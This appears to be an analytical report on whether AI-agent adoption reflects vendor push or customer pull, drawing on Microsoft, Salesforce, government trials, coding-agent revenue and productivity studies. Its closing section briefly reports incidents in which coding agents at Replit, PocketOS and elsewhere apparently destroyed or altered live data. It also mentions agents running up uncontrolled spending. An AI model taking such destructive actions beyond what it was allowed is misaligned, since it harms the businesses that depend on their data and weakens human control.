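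Both accounts could be true. Suppose 100 salespeople each sold $1 million of Foundry last year and have to double that this year, for a combined target of $200 million. If Microsoft halves the growth it expects, the Foundry target falls to $150 million, but Microsoft can keep the aggregate quota the same by adding $50 million to the targets for other AI products. Salespeople would still have found Foundry harder to sell than Microsoft had expected.

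Many customers may have wanted agents even though salespeople missed their targets. A salesperson who increased sales by 40% would have missed a 50% target, but most businesses would welcome that growth. The figures also come from only two sales units. They still show that a powerful seller can press its staff to sell agents and find that customers buy less than it planned, so vendor push evidently has limits when customers have to make a separate purchase.

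One customer's experience suggests a reason for the shortfall. According to Reuters' account of the same report, the investment firm Carlyle had used Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, for tasks such as meeting summaries and financial models. Carlyle cut its spending after struggling to get the software to pull data reliably from other applications. Carlyle had work for the product to do, so this looks like customer pull that the product failed to satisfy. A single complaint from 2025 is weak evidence about the products on sale now, but it shows why falling sales don't necessarily mean that buyers had no need.

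### Copilot seats and credits

Sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI product that works inside Word, Outlook and other office software, grew quickly. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats in January 2026, and Huamani reported more than 30 million at the end of June.

But the number of Copilot seats doesn't show how many companies use agents, because a seat includes an assistant as well as access to some agents. A law firm with 1,000 seats might use them all to summarise meetings, without anyone delegating a task to an agent. An insurer could build an agent in Foundry that handles thousands of claims without buying a single Copilot seat. So the growth in seats doesn't contradict the report about Foundry, which is a different product.

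For the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft reported growth in Copilot usage but not a new number of users (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft said that daily users had increased by nearly 50% over the quarter and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats was more than eight times higher than a year earlier.

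The most informative figure was the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing, which grew by more than 75% in the quarter. Credits pay for agents that the ordinary licence doesn't cover. Microsoft had not yet carried out its plan, described earlier, to switch on this billing by default for small firms, so those that paid by usage had set it up themselves. This suggests that they wanted something the ordinary licence didn't provide. Once the default takes effect, the count will include firms that never made that choice, and it will be much weaker evidence of pull.

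The 75% growth in customers is hard to interpret because Microsoft gave no starting number. The increase could be from 1,000 to 1,750 or from 40,000 to 70,000. A firm that spends $5 a month also counts the same in this figure as one that spends $50,000. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected office customers to take up usage-based pricing more slowly than software developers had.

Some of the seats are also in bundles. Millward reported that Microsoft had sold millions of seats of E7, a new licence that combines Copilot with security software, a system for managing agents, and everything in the cheaper E5 licence. A company might buy E7 mainly for the security software. If Microsoft counts that purchase as a Copilot seat, the total includes customers who would not have bought Copilot separately. Other customers may want every part of the bundle, so the figures don't show how many seats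 to subtract.

### Agentforce deals

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has published more than Microsoft about agents specifically. Salesforce (2025) reported that it had closed more than 18,500 deals for Agentforce, its agent platform, by the end of October 2025. About half of these, more than 9,500, were paid deals.

The other 9,000 or so deals may still have had value, since a customer may reasonably start with a free trial. The number of paid deals had also risen by 50% in a quarter. But a free deal is weak evidence of need, weaker than the earlier half-price offer, which still required the firm to pay. Even a paid deal doesn't mean that an agent is working. Salesforce reported that accounts in production had increased by 70% over the quarter, but not how many there were.

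Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had just passed $500 million, or about $53,000 for each of its 9,500 paid deals. That average suggests that many customers were buying more than a minimal subscription, although a few very large contracts could account for much of the total.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of pull. In August 2026, Salesforce's chief operating officer, Miguel Milano, said that half of bookings had come from customers who wanted more consumption and credits (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). These sales took less time than first purchases. Customers who use up their credits and quickly buy more have probably found work for the agent. Salesforce also added 2,000 paying customers in production that quarter, 70% more than in the quarter before.

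Milano's account came from the seller, and Salesforce was also moving customers to more expensive editions of its software that include agents. Salesforce (2026) reported that bookings of those premium editions had more than doubled in one quarter. A customer who upgrades may want the agents or something else in the package, as with Microsoft's E7.

The firms that install Salesforce's software were less enthusiastic. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* described a survey of these partners by the investment bank TD Cowen, which called adoption "subdued". Only a third of partners saw strong interest in Agentforce at the time. Another 56% expected interest to come later because customers needed more time, and 11% saw little immediate interest. The share of partners that met or beat their commercial targets had fallen from 43% to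 33% in one quarter.

Partners profit when customers buy agents, so they have little reason to understate demand. Their answers are consistent with rapid revenue growth if the growth came from a minority of customers. If a third of partners had enthusiastic clients, those clients could be enough to triple a new product's revenue. But the survey makes it less likely that most of Salesforce's customers were asking for agents.

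Salesforce also reported that customer attrition was close to a record low in the summer of 2026, but that figure covers all of its software, including customer databases that a company can't easily do without. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in December that the company had lengthened contracts "across all segments and types", according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Longer contracts show that customers are willing to commit, but they also mean that a disappointed customer has to wait longer to leave, so low attrition becomes less informative.

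### Salesforce's change from revenue to tasks

Salesforce changed what it published about Agentforce several times in 2026. The table shows the quarters that matter most.

| Quarter ended | Agentforce annual recurring revenue | Tasks completed in the quarter | Change in what Salesforce counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $0.5 billion | Not given | None |
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | About 1.6 billion, implied by later growth figures | None |
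| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | 3.2 billion | Revenue now included two more products |
| October 2026 | Not given | 7.2 billion | Tasks for the previous quarter restated as 4 billion |

The two products added in July were Slackbot, an agent inside the workplace chat program Slack, and Headless 360, which lets outside agents work with Salesforce data. A customer that used Anthropic's agent to search its Salesforce records could add to "Agentforce" revenue. Salesforce disclosed the change in the same line as the result, but its highlights did not include a figure under the old definition. Some of the $300 million increase since April came from the new definition, but outsiders can't tell how much.

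Salesforce's December 2026 results gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). Salesforce instead emphasised the number of tasks, which it calls Agentic Work Units. *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on the day of the results, also gave the new number of tasks but relied on "earlier company figures" for revenue.

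The 7.2 billion tasks are 125% more than the 3.2 billion that Salesforce announced in August, but only 80% more than the restated 4 billion. Salesforce used the restated number, which was fair. However, the August count covered work "across Agentforce and Slack", whereas EconoTimes described the new one as covering AI agents and features. If features include drafting and summarising, the new count no longer separates agents from assistants.

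One innocent explanation for dropping the revenue figure is that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in its ordinary licences, so any split of the price between the agent and the rest of the software is partly arbitrary. Salesforce (2026) had announced in May that Agentforce was "deeply embedded across every application" and had redrawn its revenue categories to match. *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company added the word to about two dozen products in October 2025 and removed it from some of the biggest in September 2026. For most of a year, the ordinary sales software was sold as Agentforce Sales.

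The suspicious explanation, which Faisal attributes to the news site Semafor, is that the company left out the figure because it no longer supported the company's story. Semafor first pointed out the omission and observed that companies usually drop metrics for this reason. Faisal notes that the omission doesn't prove that revenue fell. Bookings of AI products had grown by 180% from a year earlier.

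Neither explanation is complete. Salesforce announced in May that agents were part of every application, yet it still published a revenue figure in August. On the other hand, a bad quarter would have been easy to disguise. Even if revenue had not grown since July, Salesforce could have reported an increase of almost 200% from the half a billion dollars of October 2025, especially with the wider definition. To withhold the figure because of a bad quarter, it would have had to worry about investors who compared one quarter with the next. The innocent explanation seems slightly more likely to me to be the main one, but a company with excellent revenue news would probably have found a way to share it.

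Under either explanation, the change makes it harder to tell how much customers need agents. Revenue of $1.5 billion a year is about $375 million a quarter, or roughly 9 cents for each of the 4 billion restated tasks. If revenue had stayed the same while tasks rose to 7.2 billion, customers would have paid about 5 cents per task. These amounts are only illustrative, because the revenue and task figures don't cover exactly the same products, but they show that tasks can grow by 80% without customers spending more.

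### One-dollar offers to the US government

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for American federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. In September, Microsoft offered Copilot free for up to 12 months to agencies that already had its most expensive government licence.

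These prices were far below the cost of running the models. At an ordinary price of, say, $20 per user per month, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million a year. It would have to find that money in its budget, and somebody would probably ask what problem the product was meant to solve. An agency can buy the product for $1 without anyone having to ask that. Any use that would not have happened at the ordinary price is vendor-driven under the counterfactual definition, even if officials like the product.

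The offers still benefited the agencies, which could learn what the products did before spending much public money. They mostly received assistants, so the immediate risk was lower than if they had been given agents with access to payment systems. The risk grows if an agency later switches on agents in a product it never had to justify buying.

Renewals would be a good test of whether the agencies needed these products, but only if the agencies paid the ordinary price rather than another discounted one. OpenAI's first year was due to end in August 2026, but some of Microsoft's free years will not end until September 2027 because agencies could join until September 2026. Anthropic's offer ended early for political reasons, so its cancellation is not evidence of whether officials found the product useful. In February 2026, after a dispute between the company and the Defense Department over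 limits on military use, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its contracts.

### Official trials of Copilot

Governments have also run trials of Copilot and published the results, including unfavorable ones. The trials show how far users' enthusiasm can differ from measured results, but they can't show whether today's agents work, because they tested an assistant that ran on 2024 models.

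Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial of Copilot from January to June 2024 with more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. In the evaluation survey, 69% of participants said Copilot helped them work faster, 61% said it improved the quality of their work, and 86% wanted to keep it. But only about a third used it every day. People can want to keep a tool they don't use often, particularly when their employer pays for it.

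Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no control group of similar staff without Copilot.

If an hour of a civil servant's time costs £25, then 26 minutes are worth about £11. A licence at £25 a month costs a little over £1 per working day, so it would pay for itself even if users had overestimated the time saved eightfold. This is a strong argument for buying the licence, provided that staff do something useful with the time, but the trial does not show that they did.

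The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. Most of the users had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. Its evaluators combined a survey with usage data, interviews and timed tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better. They made presentations faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Although 72% of users were satisfied, the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity.

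The usage data are also hard to reconcile with a large time saving. Users averaged just over one Copilot action per working day. If these users were typical of the 20,000 people in the larger trial, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce the reported saving of 26 minutes a day. Summarizing a long report might save that much time, but rewriting an email would not.

The department's pilot was small, and three months may be too short for staff to change how they work. This kind of record still belongs near the bottom of the table above, because a department that renews its licences after such a pilot knows which tasks they help with. For example, it could buy licences for people who write a lot of summaries but not for analysts who work in Excel. A vendor's count of seats or tasks would not have shown that difference.

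### Card spending

Payment data from third parties can avoid some of these problems. Ramp, the corporate card company that criticised the Census Bureau's old survey question, publishes an index based on card and invoice payments by more than 40,000 American businesses. In late 2025, about 45% of these businesses were paying for AI products, while 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI.

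Technology companies and start-ups are more likely than, say, family restaurants to choose Ramp's software, and they are also more likely to buy AI, so the index probably overstates adoption in the American economy as a whole. At the businesses it covers, the index misses free accounts and AI that employees pay for themselves. It also counts a business with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends $1 million on AI.

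The index mostly counts products that a business decided to buy, because AI that comes in a bundle seldom appears as a separate payment. That makes it closer to a measure of customer pull than Microsoft's seat total, although it covers assistants as well as agents, and a business may buy a product because its competitors have one.

The *State of AI Report 2025*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, also used Ramp's data to measure how many customers kept paying for AI, which is similar to a renewal rate. About half of those who started paying in 2022 were still paying a year later, compared with about 80% of those who started in 2024. Many AI subscriptions are monthly, so these customers could usually have left much more easily than a company with a three-year contract. A few probably forgot to cancel, but forgetting is unlikely to have increased enough to explain the rise. Better products are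 a more plausible reason.

### Which records point to push and which to pull?

The $1 government offers and the thousands of unpaid Agentforce deals are the clearest signs of push, because those customers did not have to decide that the product was worth its cost. The clearest signs of pull come from customers who switched on usage-based billing themselves or came back for more credits, and from businesses that kept paying for subscriptions they could easily cancel. Paid seats are mixed evidence, since the totals include both people who asked for Copilot and people who received it in a package.

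The largest published numbers are also the easiest for vendors to increase. Microsoft can add seats by selling a bundle, and Salesforce can add tasks by switching on another automatic feature. The better evidence of customer pull is mostly growth rates without a starting number, such as Microsoft's 75%. So it is fairly safe to conclude that real demand for agents exists and is growing, but we can't tell from the records what share of adoption it accounts for.

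Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Microsoft and Salesforce know which customers received a discount on an agent, when the discount ended, and how much those customers were using and paying six months later. The agent's renewal rate among those customers, reported separately from renewals of other software, would be more informative than another total of seats or tasks.

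## Where do customers want agents without being pushed?

Software developers provide the clearest evidence that customers want agents without being pushed. A coding agent reads a program's files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail. A developer can install Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in minutes, without talking to a salesperson or waiting for an employer to choose one.

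### Revenue and use of coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. A year later it was earning about $2.5 billion a year, and by June 2026 more than $14 billion, according to the Chinese business column 字母榜 in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Growth then slowed sharply, with the data tracker TickerTrends putting the annual rate at about $14.3 billion in early July and $15.1 billion on 10 August. Anthropic's total revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the company's prospectus, cited in Lorica's *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) credited the growth largely to businesses that wanted Claude for coding.

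Office workers spend much less. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend an average of under $75 a month, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That could still be a fair amount, since the most expensive Copilot Business licence costs $32.

Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February 2026. By June it had more than 5 million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers other than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reported more than 40 million by October, but that total includes users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July and moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app the same month. The growth before July is better evidence of customer pull, because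 people still had to seek Codex out.

Demand has at times exceeded vendors' capacity. When OpenAI released a new model in July, use of its agents rose two and a half times in a week, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and OpenAI had to find extra capacity for its subscribers. Hitting the limit on a flat subscription is weak evidence of demand, for the same reason as with Microsoft's free Copilot Chat, but developers who then pay for more provide stronger evidence.

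Some companies have also spent far more than they planned. An AI consultant told Axios that one client's finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand, and accidental spending is not evidence of demand. It may only mean that nobody was monitoring the spending. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reported that 21% of 107 surveyed companies had no way to stop an agent's runaway spending in real time and relied on checking the logs afterwards.

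A company's behavior after it sees the bill reveals more about whether it wants agents. Claude Code's revenue kept rising through the summer, though slowly, so customers as a group did not respond to the overruns by leaving. Axios also quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Such switching is a danger for Anthropic, but the companies that switch to cheaper agents still want agents.

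### Do developers produce more with them?

People can want a tool that doesn't help them. Experiments on whether coding agents raise output have had mixed results, partly because they tested different generations of the technology.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave GitHub Copilot to a randomly chosen group of the 4,867 developers in the experiments, and that group completed about 26% more tasks. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot was an assistant that suggested code as a person typed.

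METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. This weakens any argument that relies on customer pull, because it shows that skilled people can want a tool that slows them down.

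METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they might have to do without AI, even though METR was paying them $50 an hour. This made the measurement unreliable, but it is good evidence of pull, since the developers gave up money to keep using a tool that nobody in the trial was selling them.

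Two studies from 2025 compared groups without assigning them at random. Sarkar, in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, found that companies using Cursor merged 39% more code changes after its agent became the default. Making the agent the default was itself vendor push, and it apparently helped. He, Miller and colleagues, in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The adopters sped up a great deal at first, but the gain soon faded, while their code stayed more complex and had more warnings of possible faults. Counting merged changes, as Sarkar did, could miss these problems.

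None of these results covers the models released in the second half of 2026, which are far more capable. The change between METR's two trials suggests that the benefit has grown, but its current size is uncertain.

### Mandates and subsidised prices

Vendors push coding agents too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) describes a sales campaign aimed at businesses. 董 reported that in July, within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for one of its models and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. The mandates some employers impose presumably cover developers too.

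The typical customer now more than covers the cost of running coding agents. If vendors sold these agents below cost, much of the adoption would be vendor-driven under the counterfactual definition, and a year or two ago it was reasonable to suspect this. In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, according to Lorica. By the June quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million, even after paying to train new models.

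The average could still hide a subsidy. Suppose 60% of the computing went to companies that paid $3 for each dollar it cost, and 40% to subscribers who paid 70 cents. The average would be $2.08, but the subscribers would be paying 30% less than their computing cost. Many of those subscribers are presumably the individual developers whose enthusiasm looks most like customer pull. Some would use the agent less at full price, but most probably wouldn't stop. Developers in METR's second trial in effect gave up wages for access.

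Mandates are harder to rule out as a reason for this use, and they probably inflate the number of users at large companies. But they can't explain why individuals buy their own subscriptions, and they don't fit well with a shortage of capacity, because people who use an agent only to satisfy a manager have little reason to reach their usage limits. The evidence suggests that promotion and mandates have increased the use of coding agents, but that most of it would exist without them.

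### Unapproved AI tools

Employees in other jobs also adopt AI before their employers do. In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for their *Work Trend Index*, and 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. In 2025 *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, found that about 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. The MIT sample was small, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in its result because it sells companies an approved alternative to personal tools. The Census Bureau also found that some workers used AI at firms that did not count themselves as users.

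An employee who breaks a rule or spends their own money to use a chatbot shows demand that no corporate sales team created. Nearly all of this demand is for assistants rather than agents. A claims handler can paste a letter into a personal chatbot and copy out the reply, but can't easily give a personal agent access to the insurer's payment system, because only the IT department can create the login. We therefore can't infer whether employees want agents from the scarcity of unapproved agents or the popularity of unapproved chatbots. Developers are an exception, because a coding agent can run on their own computer with the access they already have.

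The distinction is also becoming harder to draw. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent that opens files and works in other applications. Users can now go from a question to a multi-step task in one conversation, according to Rijo. An employee who signed up for a chatbot may start delegating work to an agent because the vendor changed the product.

### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

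For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations between January and May 2025. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks done on a computer, such as assessing the risk of a loan. Participants first talked about their work in a recorded mini-interview. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them completely, after considering how much they enjoyed it and whether losing it would threaten their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well existing agents could do each task.

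Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Their most common reason for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work. Enthusiasm was mostly mild, with only 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more. It also varied widely by field, and workers in arts, design and media were positive about 17% of tasks.

These ratings set a rough upper limit on demand at the time, because workers were rating a hypothetical AI system that could do the whole task, with no price mentioned. Real agents make mistakes and cost money. When Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration each task would need, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose an equal partnership between person and agent. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Many workers who say they want help from an agent may be content with a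 good assistant.

The researchers then divided the tasks into four groups:

| | Agents rated capable | Agents rated less capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| **Workers don't want it** | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they addressed. Of these matches, 41% were to tasks in the bottom row, which workers did not want to automate. Software development and business analysis attracted most of the start-ups, while many tasks that workers did want to hand over attracted few.

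This is weaker evidence of vendor push than it first appears. The other 59% of matches were to tasks that workers did want automated, and the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly among the four groups. The start-ups seem to have chosen tasks without regard to workers' wishes. They also sell to employers, who may have a good reason to automate a task that their staff enjoy. Y Combinator's companies are also a small part of an industry in which a few large firms do most of the spending.

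Still, the study shows that use is a poor guide to unmet demand. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use in the winter of 2024–25. Some of those occupations may have few workers. But vendors that build for their heaviest users will keep building for programmers, and demand from a payroll clerk who has a dull task but no suitable product won't show up in sales figures. The experts' ratings of what agents can do are out of date, so many tasks in the "R&D Opportunity" group probably now belong in "Green Light".

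### Downloadable Chinese models

Some AI models spread with almost no sales effort. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, so a company can download it, adapt it to its own data and run it on computers it controls. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. In their joint report, they attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the main website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

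Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers a customer-support assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. No discount, bundle or salesperson was involved. Engineers tried several models and kept the ones that worked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash's technology chief called a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

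The scale is less certain. Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that it mostly used American ones (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). DoorDash counted any model family it spent at least $5,000 running, so its 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, a small sum for a company of its size.

Companies that replace one model with another provide firmer evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters had built its own model from Qwen to review documents, a job it had given to Claude. Thomson Reuters already had the work, knew how one product performed and took the trouble to build an alternative, which comes close to demonstrating a need. However, Thomson Reuters sells software to lawyers, and Anysphere, which used a Moonshot model to build the coding agent in Cursor, is also a vendor. Their choice of model shows that they wanted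 a cheaper component, but not how much their own customers wanted the finished product.

The committee chairs would dispute that any of this adoption happened without a push. They say Beijing promotes free models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that state funds help the developers survive heavy losses. Whether that counts as vendor push depends on which meaning of "cost", as discussed earlier, is used. A download costs the developer almost nothing, and the company that runs the model pays for its own computing, so the price covers the running cost but none of the training cost. If Chinese developers had to recover the training cost, fewer American companies would use their models, though many would presumably buy another cheap model for the same work.

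Customers who want a product without being pushed don't necessarily choose it carefully either. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security expert, who expected companies to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. Companies that choose a model themselves have probably checked that it does the job, but they may not have checked for anything else.

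### Why pull is strongest where mistakes are cheap

Coding agents became popular when they still failed often, partly because an agent that fails often can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, checking an agent's attempt takes *C* minutes, and the agent fails with probability *p*. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time with the agent is *C* + *pT*, so the agent saves time whenever *p* is less than 1 − *C*/*T*.

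If a programming task takes an hour by hand and an agent's work can be checked in five minutes with automated tests and a quick read, the agent saves time as long as it fails less than 92% of the time. This assumes that a person redoes the failed tasks by hand. Preparing supplier payments might also take an hour, but somebody has to compare each payment with its invoice, which takes 50 minutes, so an agent saves time only if it fails less than 17% of the time. An agent that fails one time in five would save the programmer an average of 43 minutes per task but add two minutes to the accountant's work.

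The accountant could skip the check, but then it matters how hard mistakes are to undo. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file with one command, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier may never be recovered. Tests still miss some faults, as the extra complexity in He and colleagues' study suggests, and a bad change to a live system can be very expensive. But a developer can usually keep the agent's work away from customers until somebody has looked at it. 字母榜 similarly argues that coding came first because developers have clear tasks, existing code and test results that show whether the work is finished.

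Customer service falls in between. A company handles thousands of similar requests, so it can test an agent on past cases, and a mistaken £40 refund is a small loss. But customers see the reply at once, and those who get wrong advice may believe it and never complain. At Airbnb, an employee can correct a poor call summary before acting on it, but a wrong answer from the assistant goes straight to a guest.

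Companies have been much more cautious about agents that can move money or change records. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey of 60 technology executives at American wholesalers, retailers and construction firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking up information. Only 5% of the retailers let agents carry out actions, with human approval, which would be one company if the three industries were equally represented. The wholesalers still used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, and they were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as a five-year goal.

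IT departments show a similar split. Riverbed, which sells network monitoring software, found that 90% of IT managers and technology leaders wanted to use agents to run IT operations within two years. But 77% said their organisation did not want AI making operational decisions without a person's approval (Kobie, 2026, *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*). Only one in five had already automated operations. The 77% is more informative than the 90%, because respondents can say they want agents without committing to anything, and the survey came from a vendor. In IT, an agent that resets the wrong password causes a minute's annoyance, while one that misconfigures the network can stop the whole company from working. This may be why IT leads other departments in McKinsey's survey even though most IT managers insist on approving decisions.

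### Slow uptake does not prove a lack of need

Finance and IT departments may already need agents, despite these survey results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to think so in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will wait just as long if clinical trials take as many years as before.

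Companies may want an agent long before they can use one. An insurer that badly wants an agent to settle claims, for example, may first have to merge three customer databases, decide who is responsible for a wrong payment and persuade its auditors. This could take months or years, during which surveys would count the insurer as a company without an agent, even though it needed one from the start. In Riverbed's survey, only four in ten organisations had IT systems ready for agents. Coding agents avoided most of this delay because developers already kept their work in a form that software could read, test and undo.

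One weakness of this argument is that vendors can use it to excuse any disappointing product by blaming the customer's organisation. One way to tell whether a company wants agents is to look at what it does about the obstacles. A company that spends its own money on tidying its records, or moves an agent from looking things up to acting with approval, evidently wants the result. If staff still ignore an agent that has had all the access it needs for a year, organisational lag is a poor explanation.

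The agents may also not be good enough yet. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A company that tries an agent on a vague job and gives up may still need one and have good reason to wait. Strong demand from programmers is little help in predicting when agents will handle such jobs well.

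Some delay is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI use lags far behind invention partly because of safety, especially where mistakes are serious. The wholesalers that let agents look up orders but not change them can collect months of evidence about how often the agents would have been right. If a vendor wins them as customers sooner by persuading them to skip that stage, they lose their lowest-risk chance to find out whether the agents work.

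## What happened when agents were deployed too early?

Premature deployment means putting an agent into production before there is evidence that it can do the job safely and well enough. Companies seldom publish their tests, so outsiders usually judge from what went wrong and what the company changed afterwards. A failure alone is weak evidence of premature deployment, because an agent that makes one serious mistake in 100,000 tasks may have passed every reasonable test and will still make about ten in its first million.

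In the best-documented cases, most of the pressure to deploy came from a company's own executives, who wanted to cut costs or use more AI. Vendors contributed to some of the failures but were rarely the main cause.

| Case | Date | System | Who wanted it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | 2024–25 | Customer-service chatbot | The chief executive, to cut costs | Klarna recruited more human staff and kept the chatbot |
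| Commonwealth Bank | 2025 | Voice bot that sorts calls | The bank, to automate simple calls | The bank withdrew 45 job cuts |
| Replit | July 2025 | Coding agent | A customer trying it out | Replit separated test data from live data |
| Amazon | December 2025 | Coding agent | The company, which had a target for AI use | Amazon made peer review mandatory |
| PocketOS | April 2026 | Coding agent | The founder, with a supplier's encouragement | PocketOS recovered its data |
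| Meta | 2026 | Agent for account problems | The company | Meta added a missing security check |

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank used bots that mainly talked to customers, while the other four systems could change or delete things. The failures of 2024 and 2025 also involved much weaker models than those now on sale, so they are better evidence of how companies make decisions than of what agents can do today.

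### Cost-cutting in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and an early partner of OpenAI, launched its chatbot in February 2024. In its first month, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. Klarna received many routine requests and had human staff whose work it could compare with the chatbot's. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an investor's account, credits the results to clear instructions and good documentation, which a new employee would also need.

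Klarna's use of AI in customer service was a case of customer pull. Siemiatkowski had said he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and Klarna planned to shrink its workforce from 5,000 to 2,000 by not replacing people who left, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. In May 2025 he admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began a pilot in which people log in and work remotely, which Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup". He hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents that Klarna outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

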